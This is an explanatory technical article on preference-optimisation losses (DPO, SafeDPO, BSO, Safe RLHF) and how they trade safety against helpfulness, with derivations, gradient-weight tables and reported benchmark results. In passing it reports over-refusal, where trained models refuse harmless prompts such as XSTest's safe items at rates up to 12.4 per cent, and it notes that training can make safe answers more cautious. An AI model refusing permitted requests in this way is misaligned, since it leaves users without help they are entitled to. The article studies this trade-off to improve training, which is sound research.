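# How preference-optimisation losses trade safety against helpfulness in language models

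## The DPO loss and the conflict between helpfulness and safety

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and produces an answer by sampling from those probabilities piece by piece. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, a winner and a loser under some stated criterion. Training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Developers use DPO after the model has learned from a large body of text and from examples of well-written answers.

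Developers usually care about both helpfulness, which is how well an answer does what the user asked, and safety, or harmlessness, which is the absence of content that could hurt someone. The two conflict on some requests, such as a request for help with a crime, where the most helpful answer may be the most dangerous and a refusal is safe but useless. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that data collected to teach helpfulness can reward harmful behaviour whenever the winning answer is harmful.

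The conflict between helpfulness and safety predates DPO. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, and later work cites them for the finding that these goals often conflict. Their public dataset, HH-RLHF, holds about 160,000 comparisons in two parts. According to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer in one part, and in the other they provoked the model and picked the more harmful answer.

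### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, one needs a rule that links them to some underlying quality. DPO takes its rule from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer y to a prompt x a numerical reward r(x, y). An annotator who compares answers w and l then picks w with probability

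P(w beats l) = σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the annotator picks w half the time. If w's reward is higher by 1, the annotator picks w 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 per cent.

The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward changes nothing. The derivation below depends on this. The model also assigns each answer only one reward. Suppose half the annotators rank a detailed answer above a refusal because it is more useful, and the other half rank the refusal higher because it is safer. The best Bradley–Terry fit to those votes is a reward difference of zero, the same result as for two answers that annotators consider equally good.

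### From the KL-regularised objective to the loss

Before DPO, the standard way to use comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fitted a reward model, a separate network that predicts r. They then trained the language model by trial and error to produce answers with high predicted reward, under a penalty for drifting away from where it began. Written out, the language model π should maximise

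(average reward of its answers) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over answers that π produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π moves probability onto answers that are rare under π_ref. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

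*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) showed that one can skip both the reward model and reinforcement learning. The argument has four steps, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) also sets out.

The objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best possible model is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this expression back into the objective, which then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The term with Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_opt.

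Nobody can compute π_opt directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. But one can turn the equation round and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

When we put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, which subtracts one answer's reward from the other's, the β log Z(x) terms cancel because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. The result contains only the probabilities that the two language models assign to two known texts.

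The last step is to replace the unknown π_opt with the model in training, π, and to choose its parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(β g), with g = log( π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ).

The log-ratio gap g is the log-odds of the winner against the loser under the trained model, minus the same log-odds under the reference model. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. A gap of 1 nat means that the odds of the winner against the loser are e (about 2.7) times as high under the trained model as under the reference model.

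In theory, the closed form also shows how β controls the ideal model's distance from the reference. At the optimum, the gap equals the difference in reward divided by β. If 73 per cent of annotators prefer the winner, its reward is higher by 1, so the ideal model moves 1 nat away from the reference when β = 1 and 10 nats when β = 0.1. A move of 10 nats changes the odds by a factor of about 22,000. Because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens (the word fragments from which the model builds text), a winner of 100 tokens needs an average rise of only about 10 per cent in each token's probability to produce that change. A smaller β should therefore let the model move further from the reference, though the effect is less regular in practice.

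### How the gradient fades

With β = 0.1 and a gap of 10 nats, the loss is −log σ(1), or about 0.313. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so every pair has a gap of zero and a loss of log 2, about 0.693.

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters alters the loss fastest. For one pair it is

gradient of loss = −β × σ(−β g) × ( gradient of log π(w|x) − gradient of log π(l|x) ).

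The bracketed term sets the direction of the update, which raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. The factor σ(−βg) weights the pair by the probability that the model's implied rewards assign to the wrong order. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore contributes little to the update.

| Log-ratio gap g (nats) | β g, with β = 0.1 | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−β g) |
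|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The DPO loss measures change from the reference model, so it can fall while a harmful answer remains more likely than a refusal. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer 1,000 times the probability of a refusal. Training on that pair, with the refusal as winner, must raise the refusal's log-probability relative to the harmful answer's by 6.9 nats to make the two equally likely. By then, with β = 0.1, the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.406 and the pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.33. The same 6.9-nat change would produce the same loss and weight for a pair whose refusal was likely from the start.

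### One harmful prompt, two labels

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example of the conflict. A user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal consequences, while the other complies and is complete and well organised. An annotator who judges only helpfulness prefers the compliant answer, and one who judges only harmlessness prefers the refusal. The paper's method scores helpfulness and harm separately and combines them under a constraint.

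Suppose DPO trains on the same pair of answers with two opposing labels, where the helpfulness label prefers the compliant answer and the safety label prefers the refusal. If d is the log-ratio gap of the compliant answer over the refusal, the helpfulness label gives the loss −log σ(βd) and the safety label gives −log σ(−βd). Their slopes with respect to d are −β σ(−βd) and +β σ(βd). With β = 0.1 and d = 0, the slopes are −0.05 and +0.05, so the helpfulness label raises d as much as the safety label lowers it. At d = 10 nats, the slopes are −0.027 and +0.073, so the safety label has the larger effect and d falls. With equal weights, the sum of the two losses is smallest at d = 0, where the model's preference between the two answers matches the reference model's, so a model that tended to answer such questions before training still does.

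The gradients of the two losses point in exactly opposite directions, since both are multiples of the same difference between the two answers' gradients. In describing the same cancellation, *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that one loss is the negative of the other. That is too strong, because both losses are always positive and their sum never falls below 1.386.

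### The PKU-SafeRLHF data

Most experiments on this trade-off use PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons that researchers at Peking University built alongside Safe RLHF and an earlier dataset, BeaverTails. The usual choice is the version with 30,000 entries. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, report about 27,000 entries for training and 3,000 for testing. Each entry has a prompt, two answers and four annotations: which answer is more helpful, which is safer, and a safety label for each answer that marks it as harmful or not. The models trained on it are small by current standards. Kim and colleagues use models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues use models of 0.5 and 3 billion.

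The annotation method comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023). Crowdworkers first checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, and labelled the answer "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of them. A refusal or a sensible warning can therefore be safe even when the question is unsafe. The crowdworkers then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The harmlessness ranking had to place every safe answer above every harmful one.

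No such rule governs helpfulness. In these data, "helpful" means that an answer addresses the prompt clearly and well, whatever the prompt asks for. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to make methamphetamine. Accurate step-by-step instructions count as both helpful and extremely harmful. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) prints the annotators' guidelines for a later, larger release of 166,800 comparisons. The guidelines put accuracy first, followed by the amount of relevant information and how closely the answer follows the instructions. In one of their examples, two answers explain equally well how to steal a company's secrets, and the more concise one counts as more helpful.

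Refusals do not always lose under these guidelines. If both answers refuse, one that explains why and offers safety advice beats a bare apology. In another published entry, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer describes how to do it through an intermediary, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. Annotators preferred the warning for both helpfulness and safety, so DPO receives no mixed signal from that pair. The two labels can also disagree when both answers are unsafe. For a prompt about breaking into a government database, both answers explain how to do it and are labelled "unsafe", but the more helpful one is also the more harmful.

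That last entry shows why the safety label is useful alongside the harmlessness ranking. The ranking identifies the safer of two answers, but that answer may still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the model judged the preferred answer unsafe in 82.2 per cent of them. Keeping only pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser left 6,962. The 82.2 per cent figure may be partly due to the judge or the selection of pairs, since crowdworkers marked only 57 per cent of all answers unsafe in the 30,000-answer version of BeaverTails. Even so, running DPO on the harmlessness ranking alone partly trains the model to prefer one harmful answer to another.

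Li and colleagues found that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in BeaverTails favour different answers in 53.83 per cent of pairs. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on half of all pairs, so the figure fits near-independence, with a slight tilt towards opposition, better than the strong conflict that Li and colleagues infer from it. Noise in the labels also pushes the share towards one half. In the larger BeaverTails release, crowdworkers agreed with one another on only 62 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 61 per cent of harmlessness comparisons, against 82 per cent for the safety label. Whatever the cause, the effect on training is much the same, because the two labels supply opposite gradients on about half the pairs.

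### What the choice of label does to a model

Researchers report the results of this training with a few standard measures. The harmless ratio is the share of a model's answers that an evaluator classes as safe. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one, as when a user asks how to kill someone in a video game. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed comparison model. Dai and colleagues, for example, compare against the model they started training from. The trade-off frontier, or Pareto front, is the set of results where neither helpfulness nor safety can improve without the other getting worse.

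To test the effect of the labels, Kim and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter starting model twice with ordinary DPO on the 30,000-entry dataset, once on the helpfulness labels and once on the harmlessness labels. They then tested both models on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, and used GPT-5.1 to judge the responses. The model trained on helpfulness gave harmless responses to 14.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts and refused none of the safe ones. The model trained on harmlessness gave harmless responses to 81.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts and refused 4 per cent of the safe ones. Since the loss and the starting model were the same, the labels account for the difference of 67 percentage points in harmless responses. The increase in over-refusal on this test was modest compared with the gain in safety, but the test does not measure how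 good the remaining answers are.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when a developer wants both helpfulness and safety but the preference pairs conflict. From BeaverTails they drew training sets of equal size in which the helpfulness and safety labels conflicted for 0, 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the pairs. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on each set and traced a frontier by varying the weight on each goal. As the share of conflicts rose, the whole frontier moved down, meaning the models did worse on both goals. One of their methods trains a separate model for each goal and averages the parameters. With 90 per cent conflicts, the resulting model was close to the model before any preference training. This resembles the cancellation on the serial-killer prompt, but across a whole dataset.

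Removing conflicting pairs raised the frontier but also shortened it, and changing the weights moved the models over a narrower range of behaviour. Li and colleagues suspect that removing these pairs makes the data less varied, which would make it harder to push either goal to its extreme.

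## Reordering preference pairs by safety label and adding a margin

If the helpfulness and safety labels on a pair favour different answers, a developer can decide before training which label takes priority. In SafeDPO, Kim and colleagues always prioritise safety. They train on the helpfulness comparisons but reverse any comparison that ranks a harmful answer above a safe one. The rest is ordinary DPO with one extra constant in the loss, the safety margin Δ.

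SafeDPO needs a helpfulness comparison for each pair and a safety label for each answer. It doesn't need a harmlessness ranking, or the reward model and cost model (a trained scorer of harmfulness) that Safe RLHF requires. Kim and colleagues report that SafeDPO trained in 1,388 seconds, while Safe RLHF took about 35,200 seconds, including the time for its reward and cost models.

### A reward of minus infinity for unsafe answers

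The derivation starts from the KL-regularised objective behind DPO and adds a hard constraint, under which the model must give zero probability to every unsafe answer. Safe RLHF and most later methods relax this to a limit on the average harmfulness of answers, which still permits some harmful ones. Kim and colleagues keep the strict version and build it into the reward:

r_c(x, y) = r(x, y) if y is safe, and −∞ if y is unsafe.

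The closed-form solution from the DPO derivation still applies, with r_c in place of r. Unsafe answers get zero probability because they carry the factor exp(−∞). Safe answers keep the factor exp(r/β), so the ideal model still gives more weight to the more helpful ones. Kim and colleagues illustrate this order with a user who feels upset and might do something bad. An answer that encourages the user to act gets zero probability, a bare refusal is allowed, and an answer that declines to support harm but offers help with coping ranks highest.

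The solution exists only if the reference model gives safe answers, taken together, at least some minimum probability δ for every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a refusal is nearly always possible. Their proof also shows how large a finite penalty would do almost the same job as an infinite one. If C is the amount subtracted from every unsafe answer's reward, the total probability of unsafe answers stays below ε whenever

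C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β log( (1 − δ)/δ ) + β log( (1 − ε)/ε ).

Suppose β = 0.1, the reference model gives safe answers 1 per cent of its probability, and the developer wants unsafe answers below 0.1 per cent. The last two terms come to 0.46 and 0.69, so the penalty has to exceed the full range of helpfulness rewards by only about 1.15. The ideal model is therefore easy to specify, but it is harder to get near it from a finite set of pairs, which is the problem the data rules and the margin are meant to help with.

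### Keep, swap or drop

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a safe answer with a finite reward beats an answer with a reward of −∞ with probability 1, whichever of them annotators found more helpful. Kim and colleagues turn this into three rules for the training data:

- If the winner is safe, keep the pair as it is.
- If the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, swap them.
- If both answers are unsafe, drop the pair.

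SafeDPO keeps the bribery pair from the examples above, swaps the serial-killer pair so that the refusal is preferred, and drops the pair about breaking into a government database. Pairs with two safe answers stay in their helpfulness order, so the model can still learn to be useful from them.

The third rule was not in the May 2025 preprint, where Kim and colleagues swapped pairs but kept those with two unsafe answers, reasoning that the difference in reward between the two was unchanged. The published version drops these pairs because the ideal model never produces either answer. The formula alone doesn't show which choice is right, since −∞ minus −∞ is undefined. If the penalties are finite, they cancel and the helpfulness order stays the same, which supports the preprint's choice in theory. In practice, though, keeping these pairs trains the model to prefer the better-executed harmful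 answer. The preprint and the published paper report identical scores for SafeDPO at all five model sizes tested, so it is unclear which rule produced them.

All three rules treat the safety label as certain, although crowdworkers did not always agree on it. If a crowdworker wrongly marks a good answer unsafe, SafeDPO can reorder the pair so that the worse answer is preferred.

### How the margin changes the gradient

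After the swaps and deletions, Kim and colleagues could have used the DPO loss unchanged. They worried that reordering alone would suppress unsafe answers too slowly, so they added the margin. Let h be 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ( β g − (h_l − h_w) Δ ),

where g is the log-ratio gap. If both answers are safe, the extra term vanishes. If a safe winner faces an unsafe loser, the loss becomes −log σ(βg − Δ), and the weight on the pair's gradient changes from σ(−βg) to σ(Δ − βg). The direction of the update stays the same.

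Kim and colleagues use β = 0.1 and Δ = 10 in their main experiments. With these values, a safe–unsafe pair starts with a weight of 0.99995, while an ordinary pair starts at one half. The safe–unsafe pair's weight falls to one half only when the gap reaches Δ/β = 100 nats.

| Gap g (nats), with β = 0.1 | Weight, Δ = 0 | Weight, Δ = 2 | Weight, Δ = 5 | Weight, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
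| 20 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.500 |
| 150 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

A gap of 100 nats is very large. If it came entirely from making a 100-token harmful answer less likely, each token's probability would fall, on average, to 37 per cent of its value under the reference model.

At the start of training, a margin can at most double a pair's weight, from 0.5 to 1. Its effect is larger later in training. When the gaps have grown to 50 nats, a pair of two safe answers has a weight of 0.007 and a safe–unsafe pair has a weight of 0.993, about 150 times as much. Pairs that teach helpfulness therefore have less effect as the model learns from them, while pairs that teach safety keep nearly their full weight.

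### Does the margin leave the optimum unchanged?

Kim and colleagues prove that the loss has the same optimal solutions for every Δ ≥ 0. In the preprint, their proof relies on ∞ + Δ = ∞. In the published version, they argue that unsafe answers already have zero probability at the optimum, so requiring more separation does not change the optimal solutions.

The claim that the margin leaves the optimum unchanged is correct, but only because the safe answer wins every safe–unsafe pair after the swaps. For any Δ, the loss −log σ(βg − Δ) then keeps falling as g rises and approaches zero only as g goes to infinity. If safe answers won only some of the time, the optimum would be finite and the margin would move it by Δ/β nats.

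Training stops at a finite gap, so the theorem has little bearing on the trained model. Reducing the loss on one pair to 0.01 takes a gap of 46 nats without a margin and 146 nats with Δ = 10. Because the language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, continuing to widen the gap on the safety pairs can also change its answers to other prompts.

When Kim and colleagues added the margin to ordinary DPO trained on the harmlessness ranking, raising Δ from 0 to 10 increased the harmless ratio from 76.8 to 93.9 per cent. The ratio rose even though that ranking always places a safe answer above an unsafe one, which means the optimum for those pairs is again at infinity whatever the margin.

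The effect was smaller with SafeDPO itself. Kim and colleagues tried Δ = 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 on their 7-billion-parameter model, and the harmless ratio was high at every value. They take this as agreement with the theorem, but it could equally mean that the reordered data had left little room for improvement. Helpfulness deteriorated at Δ = 50. They explain that a very large margin keeps the weight close to 1, so training continues to lower the probability of the unsafe answer with no signal to stop. Rafailov and colleagues had already found that a similar method, unlikelihood training, can make a model's text degenerate. Kim and colleagues recommend values between 0 and 10.

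The result at Δ = 50 also suggests how far training moved the model. With β = 0.1, the weights under Δ = 10 and Δ = 50 differ by less than 1 per cent until the gap passes about 54 nats. Unless the two runs differ only by chance, the gaps on many safe–unsafe pairs must have grown past that point.

### Separating the swap from the margin

Kim and colleagues tested whether filtering the data would be enough, without any swaps. They trained a variant called DPO-SafeBetter only on pairs whose winner was safe, which removes every pair that rewards a harmful answer. They also added the margin to this variant and to ordinary DPO trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

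The table shows the results for 7-billion-parameter models. A trained cost model classifies each answer as harmless or harmful. A trained reward model scores helpfulness on a scale where the reference model gets 0 and a model trained with ordinary DPO on helpfulness labels gets 10.

| Training data | Harmless, Δ = 0 (%) | Harmless, Δ = 10 (%) | Helpfulness, Δ = 0 | Helpfulness, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
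| Helpfulness labels, all pairs | 38.6 | 51.6 | 10.00 | 9.18 |
| Helpfulness labels, safe winners only (DPO-SafeBetter) | 50.5 | 62.1 | 9.04 | 8.82 |
| Harmlessness ranking, all pairs | 76.8 | 93.9 | 1.04 | 3.43 |
| SafeDPO's three rules | – | 97.2 | – | 4.86 |

Filtering without a margin helps only a little. The reference model gave harmless answers to about 45 per cent of the test prompts, and DPO-SafeBetter without a margin improved on that by only about 5 percentage points. The gain is probably small because the filter discards the prompts where the harmful answer was the more helpful one, and those are the cases where a model most needs training to avoid harmful answers. The main benefit of filtering is that it avoids the damage done by DPO on all the helpfulness labels.

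Under the published rules, when both methods use a margin of 10, SafeDPO differs from DPO-SafeBetter only by including the swapped pairs. Adding those pairs raises the harmless ratio from 62.1 to 97.2 per cent and lowers helpfulness from 8.82 to 4.86. Some of the safety gain may come from having more training data, but a 35-point gain is large and supports Kim and colleagues' view that a model must train against harmful answers as well as avoid learning from them. The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the reward model learned from labels that can count competent criminal advice as helpful, so part of the lost helpfulness is help that the developer wanted to remove.

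Kim and colleagues also conclude that the margin helps only modestly by itself and that the data rules are the key factor. The first row of the table supports this, but the third does not. Ordinary DPO on the harmlessness ranking is 20.4 points less harmless than SafeDPO, and adding the margin recovers 17.1 of those points. Since both methods prefer every safe answer to every unsafe one, they differ only in how they treat pairs with matching safety labels. SafeDPO drops pairs with two unsafe answers and orders pairs with two safe answers by helpfulness.

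The data rules help even without a margin. Kim and colleagues describe SafeDPO at Δ = 0 as comparable to Safe RLHF, which had a harmless ratio of 89 per cent in their main comparison. That would put SafeDPO without a margin well above ordinary DPO using the harmlessness ranking, which had a ratio of 76.8 per cent. The margin and the treatment of the other pairs each seem to improve harmlessness further once the safe answer is preferred in every mixed pair.

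Surprisingly, the margin also raised the helpfulness of DPO on the harmlessness ranking from 1.04 to 3.43. This may be because the ranking rewards the more cautious of two safe answers, and the margin reduces the influence of those pairs by giving more weight to safe–unsafe pairs.

### How well SafeDPO carries over to other models

Kim and colleagues used the same settings to train models of 1.5, 3, 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The harmless ratio was between 95.5 and 97.9 per cent. Helpfulness was between 4.3 and 4.9 for the four smaller models and 7.6 for the largest, perhaps partly because the largest started from a stronger model. On XSTest, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 12.4 per cent of the safe prompts, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained with DPO on the harmlessness ranking.

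Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, report less favourable results. They compared SafeDPO with ordinary DPO and other methods on eight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They first taught each model to follow instructions, then ran preference training for one epoch on PKU-SafeRLHF. To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. For ordinary DPO, they built pairs in which a safe response was preferred to an unsafe one.

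On AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, the models gave unsafe answers to an average of 43 per cent before preference training, 5.6 per cent after DPO and 1.7 per cent after SafeDPO. SafeDPO had no advantage on HarmBench, another such set, where its average was 5.1 per cent, against 4.8 per cent for DPO.

The quality of ordinary answers fell sharply. A judge model scored answers to MT-Bench, a set of general questions and tasks, from 1 to 5. The eight models averaged 4.1 before preference training, 3.8 after DPO and 3.0 after SafeDPO. Google's Gemma-2 fell from 4.09 to 1.71 under SafeDPO, and its accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU dropped from 64 to 33 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen-3 hardly changed on either test, but its score on the harder ArenaHard questions fell from 4.04 to 1.67. Cherednichenko and Klypa warn that a low rate of unsafe answers means little when a model's output has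 broken down.

These results need some caution because Cherednichenko and Klypa were promoting their own method, and they tuned its settings but ran SafeDPO with its published defaults. Their peak learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also 200 times that of Kim and colleagues, though low-rank adaptation usually calls for a higher rate. Even so, the damage is consistent with how the margin affects the loss. With Δ = 10, the weight on a safe–unsafe pair hardly falls during the first 50 nats, so larger updates can change the model a lot before the loss shrinks them. A value of Δ that works with one training set-up may therefore be too strong for another.

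### Deriving the margin from a finite penalty

Kim and colleagues chose the margin because it speeds up training, and their theory does not determine how large it should be. Nguyen and colleagues derive the same term from a finite penalty, C, in their framework, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO). They subtract C from the reward r of every unsafe answer.

Take a pair in its original helpfulness order, and let p be the probability that an annotator finds w more helpful than l. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in helpfulness reward is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). The penalty changes that difference by C when exactly one answer is unsafe. At the optimum, the scaled gap is therefore

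β g = log( p / (1 − p) ) − C (h_w − h_l).

Suppose 80 per cent of annotators find an unsafe answer more helpful than a safe one. The helpfulness log-odds are then log 4, or 1.39. With C = 5, the target for βg is 1.39 − 5 = −3.61. If β = 0.1, the target gap g is about −36 nats, so the ideal model moves far towards the safe answer. Without the penalty, the target gap would be +14 nats, in favour of the unsafe answer. Any C above 1.39 reverses the sign for this pair, while a smaller C only weakens the preference for the unsafe answer.

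The penalty here changes the optimum, unlike the margin in SafeDPO. C is the amount of helpfulness reward that a developer would give up to avoid an unsafe answer. When Nguyen and colleagues fit this target with a logistic loss, they recover SafeDPO's loss exactly, with C in place of Δ.

### Why a finite sample still needs the swap

In principle, this loss could reach the right target on the original data without swaps. For the pair above, 80 per cent of votes would favour the unsafe answer and 20 per cent the safe one. At a gap of zero and with C = 5, a vote for the unsafe answer has a gradient weight of σ(−5), or 0.007, and a vote for the safe answer has one of σ(5), or 0.993. Averaged over the votes, the push towards the safe answer is about 37 times as strong as the push towards the unsafe one. The two pushes balance when the gap reaches −36 nats.

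A preference dataset usually contains only one helpfulness label for each pair. If the unsafe answer is labelled the winner, the loss does not include the opposing 20 per cent of votes. Nguyen and colleagues show that the penalty changes the weight of an update but never its direction, so a larger C can shrink the push towards the harmful answer almost to nothing but cannot reverse it. Any push towards the safe answer has to come from other pairs in which the safe answer was labelled the winner.

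Kim and colleagues had, in effect, already tested this by running ordinary DPO on helpfulness labels with Δ = 10, which uses the same loss as BSO's logistic version with C = 10 and no swaps. The theoretical optimum of this loss shifts the log-odds of every safe–unsafe pair by 100 nats towards the safe answer, but only 51.6 per cent of the trained model's answers were harmless.

Nguyen and colleagues apply the same swap and drop rules as SafeDPO but give a different reason for the swap. A very large C makes the gradients explode or vanish, so they reproduce its effect by relabelling the data and use a moderate C in the loss. This works better, but because the safe answer is now always preferred, the best gap is infinite again rather than a finite target. C therefore no longer measures how much helpfulness to trade for safety, and instead plays the same role as Δ.

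### Stronger weights for safety pairs

BSO also allows losses other than the logistic one. Nguyen and colleagues treat training as matching two ratios, one from the annotators' preferences and one from the model's probabilities with the safety penalty included. They measure the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, which is built from a convex function and is zero only when the two ratios agree. Every choice of convex function has the same optimum but weights the pairs differently during training.

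For a safe winner and an unsafe loser, the model's ratio is R = exp(C − βg), which is large when the model has not yet separated the two answers. The logistic loss gives the pair a weight of R/(1 + R), which can never exceed 1. Nguyen and colleagues prefer a weight that keeps growing:

weight = ( R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ) ) / 4.

The amplification parameter λ controls how fast the weight grows with R. At R = 1 the weight is 0.5 for every λ, the same as in DPO. At R = 10 it is 4.1 for λ = 0.2 and 25 for λ = 1, compared with 0.91 under DPO's logistic loss.

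BSO scored higher than SafeDPO and Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmless ratio when tested on Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Its advantage was larger on the smaller model. A separate evaluation of the Llama model, with DeepSeek-V4 as the judge, gave the same ranking.

To test the effect of the penalty for harm, Nguyen and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model with eight values of C from 5 to 50, keeping λ at 0.2. Low values preserved helpfulness but barely improved safety. The best balance came at C = 30, where the model was slightly more harmless than the one trained with SafeDPO. From C = 40 upwards, both the harmless ratio and helpfulness fell.

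The weak result at low C is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that reordered data is enough even without a margin. Nguyen and colleagues used the same data rules, but their results may differ because of their different loss or their much smaller model, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

Nguyen and colleagues then fixed C at 30 and varied λ from 0 to 1. Performance peaked at 0.2 and declined gradually at 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.6 and 1.0, both helpfulness and safety collapsed. They conclude that pairs with matching safety labels help keep training stable, and that putting too much weight on the safe–unsafe pairs overwhelms this effect.

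The printed formula suggests that this happens even at the best setting. With C = 30 and λ = 0.2, a safe–unsafe pair begins with a weight of about 10^15, while a pair of two safe answers begins at 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues cap the overall size of each update, but this scales down the contributions of all pairs in a batch by the same factor. If the code follows the formula, the safe pairs would therefore have almost no influence whenever the batch contains a safe–unsafe pair. BSO's better results may then come more from how the optimiser handles these extreme weights than from the balance between the two kinds of pair that the theory describes.

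## Combining the two goals by weights, constraints or a joint label

SafeDPO never favours a harmful answer for being more helpful. Most other methods let helpfulness offset some harm, and a weight sets how much. The developer picks this weight by hand, or an algorithm adjusts it until the model meets a safety target. Safe RLHF introduced this approach to language models with reinforcement learning, and later methods adapted it to DPO.

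### Safe RLHF and the price of harm

Dai and colleagues train two models on the separate annotations. The reward model r learns from the helpfulness comparisons. The cost model c learns from the harmlessness ranking and, through an extra loss term, from the safety labels. This term pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it, so the sign of c classifies an answer as safe or unsafe. In the first round of training, this classification matched the crowdworkers' labels for 95.6 per cent of test answers, but the cost model matched their ranking for only 74.5 per cent of pairs.

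Dai and colleagues start from the same hard constraint as SafeDPO. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee it for every possible text, so they limit the average cost instead:

maximise (average r), subject to (average c) + d ≤ 0.

The constant d sets how strict the limit is. To solve the problem, they use the method of Lagrange multipliers, which turns a limit into a price. The model now maximises

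(average r) − λ × ( (average c) + d ),

where λ ≥ 0 is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels. During training, λ rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once the model is within it. Ji and colleagues had already used an adjustable λ of this kind with the BeaverTails data.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that process images, gives an explicit rule for the adjustment:

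log λ_new = log λ_old + η × λ_old × ( (average c) + d ).

Here η is a step size, and a running average of recent costs approximates the true average. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, a cost 2 above the limit raises λ to 1.22, and a cost 2 below it lowers λ to 0.82. The method also divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the updates from growing with λ. The reward and the cost have equal weight at λ = 1, while the cost has 80 per cent of the weight at λ = 4.

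Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the starting model's answers harmful, but only 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The adjustable λ explains only part of these gains, because each round also added new annotations, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that it still handled badly.

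To test the adjustment itself, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but with GPT-4 as the judge, those models still did worse than Safe RLHF.

In theory, a fixed weight should do as well as an adjusted one. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the ideal model under a cost limit is also the ideal model for one particular fixed λ. Adjusting λ helps to find that value but cannot produce a better trade-off than it gives. Safe RLHF's advantage may therefore arise because the best value lies between the seven weights tested, or because changing λ alters the path that training takes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

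### Why a limit on the average permits unsafe answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 have a cost of −5 and 10 have a cost of +40. The average cost is −0.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though a tenth of its answers are seriously harmful. Very safe answers to some prompts can offset very harmful answers to others. Training can therefore meet the limit by making safe answers more cautious without changing the harmful ones.

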